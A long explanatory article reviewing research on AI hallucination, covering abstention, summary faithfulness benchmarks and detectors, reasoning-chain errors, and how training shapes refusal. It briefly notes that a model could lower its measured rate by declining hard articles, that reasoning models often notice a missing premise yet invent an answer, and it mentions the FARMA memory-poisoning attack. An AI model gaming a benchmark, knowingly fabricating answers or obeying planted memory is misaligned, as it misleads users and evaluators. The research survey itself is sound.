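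The knowledge stored in a model's parameters also affects how well it searches. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" where the context clearly points to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and read the wrong pages.

A model's ability to recognise when it doesn't know an answer is more useful if it can search, because it can then look the answer up instead of just declining. A model that is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to search. Jackson and colleagues therefore think that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have little factual knowledge but guess relatively rarely, may suit systems with search tools.

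### What abstention costs the user

Without search, the user gets no answer when the model abstains. Someone who asked Fable 5.1 a set of 100 questions like those in AA-Omniscience would get about 67 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The hypothetical model with Argon's hallucination rate would give about 46 right answers and two wrong ones, and leave around 52 questions unanswered or only partly answered. Its user would get about 22 fewer wrong answers but also about 22 fewer right ones.

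Whether that is a good exchange depends on how easily the user can spot a mistake. A programmer who asks for the name of a function can check the answer within seconds by running the code, so a wrong guess does little harm and a refusal is just annoying. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a drug may have no quick way to notice an error. A 90 per cent threshold implies that one wrong answer is as bad as nine refusals, and for the nurse it could easily be worse.

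A model with a low hallucination rate is also not necessarily useful, since a model can reach zero by refusing every question. In one set of results for the original version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, but it is so small that it could probably answer few of the questions correctly. The rate is therefore only meaningful alongside accuracy.

A model that is unsure can still be useful by giving part of an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that models can express doubt in many ways, such as leaving out an uncertain detail, asking the user a question or replying "Sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. AA-Omniscience gives no credit for such responses. One of its sample questions is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. A response that admits ignorance but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet scores the same as a blank, even though a student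 could quickly check the two names and find that the answer is Ginet.

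## Summaries of long documents

When models summarise a document, they add statements that it does not support, even though having the text in their input removes the main reason for guessing, which is the need to recall information. In the years before ChatGPT, they did this very often, even with short news stories.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had four models of the time summarise 500 BBC articles in one sentence each. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. All three marked at least one of the same words in 73 to 79 per cent of the models' summaries, and in 77 per cent of the one-sentence introductions that BBC journalists had written for the same articles.

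The journalists scored so badly because an introduction often contains a fact that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, such as a year or a first name. The models had trained on about 204,000 of these introductions and learned to add facts too. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but more than 90 per cent of the models' additions were wrong. The models also misrepresented information that was in the article in 17 to 20 per cent of their summaries, compared with 7 per cent for the journalists.

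One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It also mentions then-mayor Boris Johnson and Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, Sadiq Khan. One model's summary opens with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" and says he is now running for the job. Khan had not yet been mayor, so the model had attributed Johnson's position to him. It also left out Goldsmith, whose nomination was the article's main news.

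### What length adds

That mix-up happened in a single news story. A company's annual report or a court judgment can run to a hundred pages, with dozens of people, dates and amounts that a model could mismatch. Related facts may also be far apart in the text.

Consider an invented 90-page report by a hospital group. Page 12 describes a new emergency unit at Northfield Hospital. Page 54 opens a chapter on Southgate Hospital, which has a new unit of its own, and page 57 reports that "since the new unit opened, the average wait has fallen by 40 minutes". The model's summary reads:

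"Northfield's new emergency unit has cut the average wait by 40 minutes."

Page 57 doesn't name the hospital, so the model has to connect the sentence to a chapter heading three pages earlier. Once it has written "Northfield's new emergency unit has", the passage about a new unit and shorter waits is a very natural continuation. The summary takes every detail from the report but connects them incorrectly.

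This kind of error is also hard to detect. Someone who searches the report for "40 minutes" finds page 57, which seems to confirm the summary. An automatic checker that compares the claim with one short passage at a time can miss the error too, because the heading that refutes the claim is in another passage.

Long documents usually get long summaries, and a summary with more claims is more likely to contain at least one error. A higher hallucination rate per summary for long documents therefore does not by itself show that models process them less reliably.

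### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes a widely used ranking of models on this task. The ranking's first version, from 2023, used about 1,000 mostly short texts. By late 2025 the leading models' scores were too similar for the ranking to separate them well, and Vectara replaced the dataset.

Vectara's new dataset has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. They cover ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

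Each model receives an article and the same instruction to write a concise, factual summary using only information in the article, without inferring anything. The summary must keep the article's tone and be no more than 20 per cent of its length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should decline the task with a set sentence.

Vectara's detector, called HHEM, then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is

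*H* = 100% × (summaries scoring below 0.5) / (articles that the model summarised).

Because Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, a model could lower its rate by declining to summarise the hardest articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its list of the 25 best models at launch included only those that summarised at least 95 per cent.

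Because of the cut-off, a summary that scores 0.51 counts as clean, just like one that scores 0.99, and a summary with one wrong date can count the same as one that is mostly invented.

When the test launched, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3 per cent. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 were close behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6 per cent and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which can reason before they answer, also exceeded 10 per cent. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a model.

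Chance can't explain the gap between 3.3 and 13.6 per cent, because with 7,700 articles the margin of error is less than one percentage point either way. But a large sample doesn't correct for bias in the detector.

Hallucination rates generally rose with length across ten groups of articles. They were also consistently higher for the 3,939 articles that Vectara classed as complex than for the 3,792 simpler ones. Its example of a simple text is a journalist's account of living with panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a passage from a computer chip manual explaining how 16 pins control what the chip does when it starts up.

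A summary of the manual could easily confuse the function of one group of pins with that of another. So details can be merged even in a summary of a short document, if it describes several similar items. If the longer articles in the dataset are also more technical, some of the apparent effect of length is due to complexity. The number of claims in each summary probably explains some of this effect too.

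### Why some reasoning models did badly

The high rates for reasoning models are surprising, since these models do better on most other difficult tasks. Vectara's launch announcement doesn't explain them, but the company had looked into a similar result earlier in 2025. On the old dataset, DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was built on, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*.

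Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* gives an example in which the source text contained only the name of a programme, *Weekly Idol*, and a sentence naming its two hosts. R1 described the programme as "a South Korean television show", which is true, but the text doesn't mention South Korea. Vectara suspected that R1 was "overhelping", or adding background that might help readers.

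Vectara also doubted that reasoning itself was the main cause. Its head of developer relations, Ofer Mendelevitch, told Semafor that the problem lay in the fine-tuning. Developers who train a model to reason must also preserve its other abilities, and he thought DeepSeek had done this less well than others. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had the lowest rates in that comparison, which supports his view.

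There is better evidence that helpful additions can lower a model's ranking. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label 750 summaries by ten models. The annotators marked each suspect phrase as one of the following:

- **Unwanted:** the passage contradicts it, or it is an unsupported addition that is not true either.
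- **Benign:** the passage does not support it, but it is true or sensible and a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** reasonable people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared third place when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with at least one in 48 per cent of its summaries. When benign and questionable ones counted too, its rate rose to 83 per cent and it fell to seventh. More than a fifth of its summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition. (All these rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases.)

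Overhelping could therefore explain a good part of the high rates in late 2025. A model with more knowledge has more to add, and one that has learned to reason may draw conclusions from the article even though the instruction forbids it. But the overall rates combine harmless additions, such as "South Korean", with serious errors, such as an invented death toll, so they can't show how many of the additions were harmless.

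Staying closer to the article's wording is a more likely explanation for the low rates than small size. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.2 are both large models, and in *FaithBench* the smallest models were among the worst. Close wording suits someone who wants a strict summary of a contract, but a reader new to Korean television might prefer R1's version.

Whether harmless additions should count as errors depends on what the test is meant to measure. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may include true background that improves it. Vectara's instruction rules this out, so counting R1's addition is fair in a test of following instructions, but less fair in a measure of how often models mislead people.

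### How well detectors work

All these rates depend on the detector, and Vectara sells the one it uses, HHEM. Its announcement of the new ranking ends by inviting readers to buy access to HHEM and to a companion program that corrects hallucinations. The company therefore has an interest in showing that even the best models need checking. To its credit, its employees wrote much of the research showing the detector's weaknesses.

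In *FaithBench*, they tested HHEM and other detectors against the annotators' labels, using a measure called balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of hallucinated summaries flagged + share of sound summaries passed).

A detector's score is the average of two rates: the share of hallucinated summaries it catches and the share of sound ones it passes. A detector that passes every summary therefore scores 50 per cent, as does one that guesses at random. One that catches 30 per cent of the hallucinated summaries and passes 94 per cent of the sound ones scores 62 per cent, about the best result any detector achieved. RAGAS, which used GPT-4o to check each summary claim by claim, scored 62.3 per cent. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.3 per cent and its free version 52.0 per cent.

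These figures make the detectors look worse than they usually are. Bao and colleagues used five detectors, including the free version of HHEM, and kept the passages on which the detectors disagreed most often. This removed most obvious hallucinations, because detectors catch them easily and so tend to agree on them. Some passages also came from material designed to trick models, for example by describing two unrelated people in the same profession so that a summary would confuse them.

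Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on three other sets of summaries as well. These are the balanced accuracies when each detector judged a whole summary at once:

| Detector | AggreFact (older models) | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1, free version | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
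| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

On ordinary summaries, the better detectors reached about 80 per cent. HHEM did better on AggreFact, whose summaries come from models that predate ChatGPT, than on summaries by newer models. It is much smaller than the other three, so running it on thousands of articles takes little compute. The leaderboard uses a commercial version that may be better than the free one, but *FaithBench* found only a small difference between the two.

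Splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM's score on the hardest set from 52.6 to 66.7 per cent, but lowered it slightly on AggreFact and by more on TofuEval. A single claim is easier to check than a paragraph, but its meaning can be unclear without the surrounding text.

In *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues analysed the errors of 13 detectors. For nine of them, more than 70 per cent of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had passed as sound. Missed hallucinations also seem likely to be the main error behind the low rates on Vectara's leaderboard. HHEM flagged only 3.3 per cent of Flash-Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged many sound ones, but it may have missed many bad ones.

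As with the judge in *HalluHard*, a detector's errors can narrow the measured gap between good and bad models. If the detector catches 60 per cent of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 3 per cent of sound ones, two models with true hallucination rates of 3 and 20 per cent would have measured rates of 4.7 and 14.4 per cent.

The order of the two models would still be right if the detector made the same errors on both, but it may not. The detector has more chances to go wrong when a summary rephrases the article's sentences than when it copies them, because copied sentences are easy to verify. Two models that hallucinate equally often could therefore get different scores because of their style. Tamber and colleagues concede that a program that copied out the article would never hallucinate by their measure.

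### Showing the judge what people found

Tamber and colleagues responded to these weaknesses with *FaithJudge*, which also uses a language model as a judge. Before assessing a new summary, the model receives other summaries of the same article, along with the hallucinations that people found in them and their labels. If two of nine earlier summaries of a story confused its two footballers, the judge has examples of that error when it assesses the tenth.

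The test used the ten summaries that *FaithBench* has for each article. The judge received the annotations for nine and assessed the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0 per cent. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 sound ones.

That result excludes the benign and questionable cases. When Tamber and colleagues included them and counted both as hallucinated, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for the same model without the examples. Even with the examples, the judge misses about a fifth of the unwanted hallucinations.

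*FaithJudge* also ranks models more like people do. Among the 45 possible pairs of ten models, its ranking disagreed with the human one on six, while Vectara's existing leaderboard disagreed on 16. However, the ranks published in *FaithBench* for the same ten models imply only five disagreements for the leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues combined the annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard may also have changed in between, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

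Absolute rates depend heavily on which model does the judging. When 511 of o3-mini's responses were judged in this way, o3-mini itself counted 64 as hallucinated, Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 29 and Llama 4 Maverick counted 94. All three judges still ranked the three models in almost the same order. A published rate of 12 per cent is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge is named, but a large gap between two models under the same judge is more trustworthy.

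The overall rate also depends on the mixture of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 7.6 per cent, but its rate was 25 per cent on the hard *FaithBench* articles and less than 1 per cent on answering questions from a passage.

Reasoning models also do better under this method. In later results from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 6.7 per cent and an updated DeepSeek-R1 had 9.8 per cent. Two OpenAI models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did worse, at 11.9 and 15.9 per cent. These results don't contradict Vectara's main ranking, which uses different articles, tasks and a different judge, but they make it hard to argue that reasoning generally makes summaries less faithful.

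A serious limitation of *FaithJudge* for long documents is that people must first annotate several summaries of the same text. The middle half of the *FaithBench* passages, by length, have 106 to 380 words. Annotating ten summaries of a 24,000-word report would take far longer, and people would have to repeat the work for every new report.

### Detectors and people on longer texts

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested detectors on longer texts. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers by three models to questions about a supplied text. The texts include encyclopaedia articles, web pages and medical documents, and the longest has 94,000 characters, or around 15,000 words. People labelled every sentence of each answer, and an answer counted as hallucinated if any sentence was unsupported.

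The measure here is the F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinated answers that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| The same judge, shown three examples | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude: compares repeated answers | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
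| Mistral-7B, trained on labelled answers | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

All the detectors did clearly worse on texts longer than 5,000 characters (about 800 words). The longest articles in Vectara's dataset are many times that length. Another method, which relies on a model's internal activity, could not process 14 to 22 per cent of the answers because the texts were too long.

Part of the drop may come from the use of F1, which falls when hallucinations are rarer, even if the detector is equally good. For example, a detector that catches 80 per cent of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 25 per cent of sound ones has an F1 of 0.71 when 35 per cent of answers are hallucinated, but 0.57 when 20 per cent are. If the long texts in TRIVIA+ produced fewer hallucinations, the detectors would seem to get worse for that reason alone. This is less likely to explain why some detectors lost more than twice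 as much F1 as others.

TRIVIA+ also contains answers to questions, not summaries. An answer usually depends on a few places in the text, whereas a summary draws on all of it, so I expect long summaries to be at least as hard for detectors.

The tests that developers use to demonstrate a detector can also be too easy. The trained Mistral detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a dataset in which a model was told to write wrong answers, but 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the models made mistakes without being told to.

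People also find long texts difficult. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77 per cent of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89 per cent. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six opinions on each sentence. Even with much shorter texts, the annotators for *FaithBench* sometimes agreed no more than chance would predict until they discussed their differences. So when a detector disagrees with a single annotator's label, the detector may well be right.

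Books are the extreme case among long documents. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that their length makes summaries far harder to evaluate, for both people and computers. Reading a novel takes many hours, and few research projects can pay somebody to do that before checking the summary.

FABLES, a 2024 study, recruited people to check summaries of whole books they had already read. They went through the summaries claim by claim and marked the errors. The models it tested are now old, but the errors it found are still instructive because many of the false claims could be refuted only by reasoning over the whole book.

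Suppose a summary of a novel ends with "Clara forgives her brother". No single sentence in the book directly contradicts this, but Clara returns his letters unopened in chapter 9, leaves the room when he arrives in chapter 22, and sells the house in the last chapter to keep him from inheriting it. A reader of the book knows at once that the summary is wrong. A detector that looks for the passage most similar to the claim might accept the claim after finding a scene in which Clara tells a friend that she ought to forgive him.

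### What a check of the claims leaves out

A summary can pass every such check and still mislead by leaving out information. One summary of the London article reads "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election". Everything in it is correct, but it omits which party chose him.

Two separate measures make the difference clear:

faithfulness = (claims in the summary that the source supports) / (all claims in the summary)

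coverage = (key points of the source that the summary includes) / (all key points of the source).

In a hypothetical example, a 100-page safety review of a drug has six key points, one of which is a risk of liver damage. A summary makes eight claims, all of them supported, and includes every key point except the liver damage. Its faithfulness is 100 per cent and its coverage is 83 per cent, but the omission could endanger a patient with liver disease. A summary that included the warning but got the year of the review wrong would have lower faithfulness and do much less harm.

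Vectara's leaderboard and *FaithJudge* measure only faithfulness, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't assess whether a summary is useful. This favours models that write short summaries, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Omissions are also harder to score, because somebody has to decide what the key points are, and a doctor and an investor would choose different ones from the same drug review. Any summary of a long document omits most of it, so an omission is an error only if the reader needed what was left out.

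A summary can overgeneralise a finding without inventing any facts. In a 2025 paper on summaries of scientific research, Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models often state a study's results more broadly than the study does. For example, if a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 120 women aged 60 to 75 over eight weeks, a summary might read "The drug lowers blood pressure". This omits the age, sex and duration and changes the past tense to the present, which turns a finding about 120 women into a general rule.

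A strict checker should reject that sentence because the study doesn't show that the drug works in young men, but a lenient one will accept it as a fair paraphrase. Detectors are unreliable on such borderline cases. *FaithJudge* flagged 38 of the 67 summaries that *FaithBench* annotators found questionable and passed the other 29.

Long documents make the problem worse, since a result and its limits may be many pages apart. A clinical report might give the fall in blood pressure on page 3, the patients' ages on page 20 and a warning about the short follow-up on page 70. A checker that looks only at page 3 will find the summary's claim supported, even if the summary leaves out the ages and the warning.

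One way to catch both problems is to check whether the summary answers its readers' questions. Maynez and colleagues mention earlier research that scored summaries by whether they contained the answers to a set of questions. For the drug, the questions might be who took it, for how long, and what harm it did. A summary that leaves out the liver damage or the patients' ages would fail, even if all its claims were true. Their own automatic test instead took questions from the summary and looked for the answers in the article. Its results had almost no correlation with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness (0.04). For a long document, the questions would probably have to come from someone who knows it well and knows what its readers will use it for.

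## Reasoning whose steps do not hold

A reader can check a summary against its source document. But a conclusion that a model reaches by reasoning may not appear in any document, so the reader has to check the steps that led to it. Most leading models now write a chain of thought before they answer, so there are many steps to check.

### Four ways a chain can fail

Suppose a patient has to take 250 mg of a drug three times a day for seven days, and the pharmacy stocks 125 mg tablets. Each dose is two tablets, so the patient needs 2 × 3 × 7 = 42. Here are four invented ways for a model to get this wrong:

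| Failure | What the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "The tablets are 250 mg, so each dose is one tablet. 1 × 3 × 7 = 21." | 21 |
| Invalid step | "Two tablets per dose and three doses make five tablets a day. 5 × 7 = 35." | 35 |
| Answer that does not match the steps | "2 × 3 × 7 = 42. The patient needs 24 tablets." | 24 |
| Justification made up after the answer | The user has added "I make it 36". The model settles on 36 and writes: "The course ends on the seventh morning, so it covers six full days. 2 × 3 × 6 = 36." | 36 |

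A pharmacist can find the false premise by reading the label, the invalid step by redoing the sum, and the mismatch by comparing the last two sentences. The made-up justification is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary mistake about the length of the course. To tell the difference, someone has to ask the question again without the user's guess and check whether the answer still mentions six days.

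Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 312 papers and company reports and drew up a similar scheme. They also record whether later steps reuse an error, because that changes what has to be corrected. In one of their cases, a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, got three more remainders wrong, and used them in later products to reach 27 instead of 3. Correcting only the final answer would leave the earlier errors in place.

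In another case, a model correctly showed that each of two pairs of clues was enough to identify the number 43, then picked a multiple-choice option that contradicted this. To catch the error, it needed to compare its answer with its earlier steps.

People can usually agree on where a chain of reasoning goes wrong. Two members of a laboratory independently marked 48 chains for the review, and in 41 they agreed on where the first error was or that there was none. They had the full text of each chain, but some companies show users only a summary or hide the chain altogether. Those users can still check the answer but can't find the step that made it wrong.

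### Errors that grow within one answer

Before reasoning models, chatbots usually gave their answer first and explained it afterwards. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what this did to the explanations. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 yes-or-no questions in each of three tasks. When a model answered wrongly, they took the false claim from its explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. These are the results for GPT-4:

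| Task | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Wrong answers whose false claim GPT-4 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? | Always yes | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Did this US state ever have a senator who studied at this university? | Always no | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? | Always no | 88.4% | 94.3% |

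GPT-4 answered no when asked whether 9,677 is prime, and gave 13 × 745 = 9,677 as its reason. The product is 9,685, and when asked separately, GPT-4 could identify that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT identified about two-thirds of its own. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain most of these claims, though it does explain some. For example, GPT-4 invented a Dartmouth degree for Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, and repeated the claim when asked about it separately.

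The trouble starts with the first word, which was "yes" or "no" in about 96 per cent of GPT-4's answers. A model has a limited amount of computation for each token, while testing whether a large number is prime or tracing a route takes a series of dependent steps. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, such problems don't fit into the computation for one token once they are big enough. The first word is then a guess, and the rest of the answer has to follow from it. After "No, 9,677 is not a prime number", the natural continuation is a pair of factors.

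The error rates exaggerate how badly the models did, because the correct answer never varied within a task. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time, so GPT-4 must have favoured the wrong answer in all three tasks. Favouring "no" was sensible for the prime numbers, since only about one in nine numbers picked at random from that range is prime.

A habit of saying "no" could also explain part of GPT-4's success at recognising its false factors, since "no" was the correct answer to those follow-up questions. It can't explain the flight results, where GPT-4 first said "yes" when asked about the route and then "no" when asked about one of the flights in it.

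Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut GPT-4's average error rate from 83.4 to 3.9 per cent and ChatGPT's from 60.1 to 9.4 per cent. Reasoning models now work this way without being told to, so the original rates are out of date. But a mistake in one step can still lead to more in later steps. In one step-by-step answer, ChatGPT listed three onward flights from a city that had two, then used the third in its route. Of the 58 errors that GPT-4 still made, 55 contained a false claim that it identified as false when asked separately. Mistakes in a conversation can also carry over from one reply to the next.

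It is less clear how often this happens in current models. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning chains containing a wrongly recalled fact led to wrong answers more often. The researchers observed these errors rather than inserting them, so hard questions might have caused both the wrong facts and the wrong answers. An attack called FARMA provides direct evidence by planting forged reasoning in a model's stored memory and getting the model to reuse it later. This shows that such reuse can happen, but not how common it is without an attacker.

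### Training on problems that always have an answer

A model can also go wrong at the start, by accepting a problem that has no answer. Developers train models to reason partly by giving them mathematics problems with known solutions and rewarding attempts that reach the right answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this training affects a model's willingness to decline to answer.

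They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems. To get unsolvable problems, they had OpenAI's o3-mini take solvable ones and remove a necessary detail or make it vague. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The list must run from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", there is no single answer. A model that had been through ordinary reinforcement training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. That is a possible answer, for a list running from 27 to 44, but the problem does not give the length of the list.

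Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Even so, refusals fell after ordinary training for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On one set of unsolvable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30 to 8 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unsolvable ones. The table compares the two kinds of training, using the same word problems for refusals and a standard set of 500 solvable problems for accuracy:

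| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, 10% unsolvable | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

The smallest model learned almost nothing from this mixture, but its average refusal rate reached about 90 per cent when 30 per cent of the problems were unsolvable. Accuracy fell more on other tests. The three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 percentage points on a set of recent competition problems, though that set has only 40 questions.

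The rewards explain the change. In ordinary training, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, as in the tests that reward guessing. In the mixed training, a refusal also earns 1 point if the problem is unsolvable. Suppose a model has reason to put the chance that a problem is unsolvable at *u*, and would solve it with probability *q* if it is solvable. Refusing earns *u* points on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*q*, so refusing pays when

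*u* > (1 − *u*)*q*.

When *u* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5, refusing scores 0.4 and answering scores 0.3. In ordinary training *u* is always zero, so refusing is never the better choice.

The same formula shows a limitation of the remedy. If a problem clearly has an answer but the model has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it, guessing still has a higher expected reward than refusing. The mixed training therefore encourages a model to identify defective questions, but not to refuse valid ones that it is unlikely to answer correctly.

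Shi and colleagues report that the habit of refusing spread to factual questions nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of these questions rose from 1 to 94 per cent. All the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the models had also begun refusing factual questions that do have answers. The training data may have encouraged some needless refusals, because about 13 per cent of the o3-mini problems the researchers checked were not properly unsolvable.

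### Whether reasoning makes models answer too readily

Larger models show a similar pattern on a wider range of questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. Others rest on a false assumption, concern something nobody knows, or depend on opinion or recent events. A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem, even if it also gives a partial answer.

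The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, the focus of their training. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, it solved more problems but abstained no more often on one dataset and less often on another. Checkpoints from successive stages of a third model's training showed that abstention fell at the stage that rewards correct final answers, which agrees with Shi and colleagues.

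The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the 24 per cent figure comes from only two reasoning models. Newer results are more mixed. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared 13 models with reasoning switched off and on, which rules out differences between models as an explanation. Reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points when the models had no documents to consult. With retrieved documents, it raised correct abstention by 11.6 points on average in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven models.

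In another test with short factual questions, Fan and colleagues found that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more than the ordinary version, especially on obscure facts. With DeepSeek's models, the reasoning versions abstained less. The researchers suggest that "effective" thinking makes a model better at recognising when it lacks an answer. That is plausible, but they don't measure effectiveness separately, so for now "effective" mostly describes the result. They also found that models abstained more readily on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones, perhaps because a model has learned just enough about an obscure work to make a guess worthwhile.

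For some recent models, the amount of reasoning has little effect on how often they hallucinate. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses questions about artificial worlds in which researchers know every fact. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8 per cent of cases both without reasoning and at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2 per cent without reasoning to 8.1 per cent at its highest setting. Most of the increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7 to 27.1 per cent.

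A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model can tell when the right answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. Even when the options included the right answer, abstention ranged from zero for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 per cent for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically clear for just two models. General caution seems to explain much more of the variation than any ability to notice that the right answer was missing.

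These studies do not show that better reasoning makes models less truthful. Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a case in which a single change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability, with the starting model, the questions and everything else held fixed, and found none. In one comparison of 12 pairs of systems, the four that learned from worked examples before reinforcement training improved on both sets of factual questions, while the three trained by reinforcement alone got worse on one of them. But the systems also differed in their data and rewards, so this comparison does not show that reasoning itself caused the decline.

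The experiment with unsolvable problems doesn't contradict this finding. Although it held the starting model fixed, it measured refusals of defective questions, not factual accuracy. The best-supported conclusion is the narrower one that rewarding only final answers on solvable problems makes models more willing to answer defective ones.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model's written reasoning often contains an objection that should have kept it from answering. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning chains than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't use this information when they respond.

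*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The last 20 minutes cost $4, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate *r*, so the total can only be written as 16*r* + 4 dollars. The model notes within a few sentences that the initial rate is missing, but then makes one up, reasons in circles for thousands of tokens and gives an exact price. When Qwen3-4B noted a missing premise in its reasoning, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

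Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, analysed answers from 83 people and found that they spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The reasoning models they tested abstained less reliably than people and tended to write longer chains of reasoning when a question had no answer. The models needed at most about the first quarter of the chain to identify the missing information, so most of what followed was wasted or harmful.

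One remedy relies on the model having already found the problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the training reward to penalise reasoning that continues after the model has settled whether something is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7 per cent on average, and the chains of reasoning became 44 per cent shorter.

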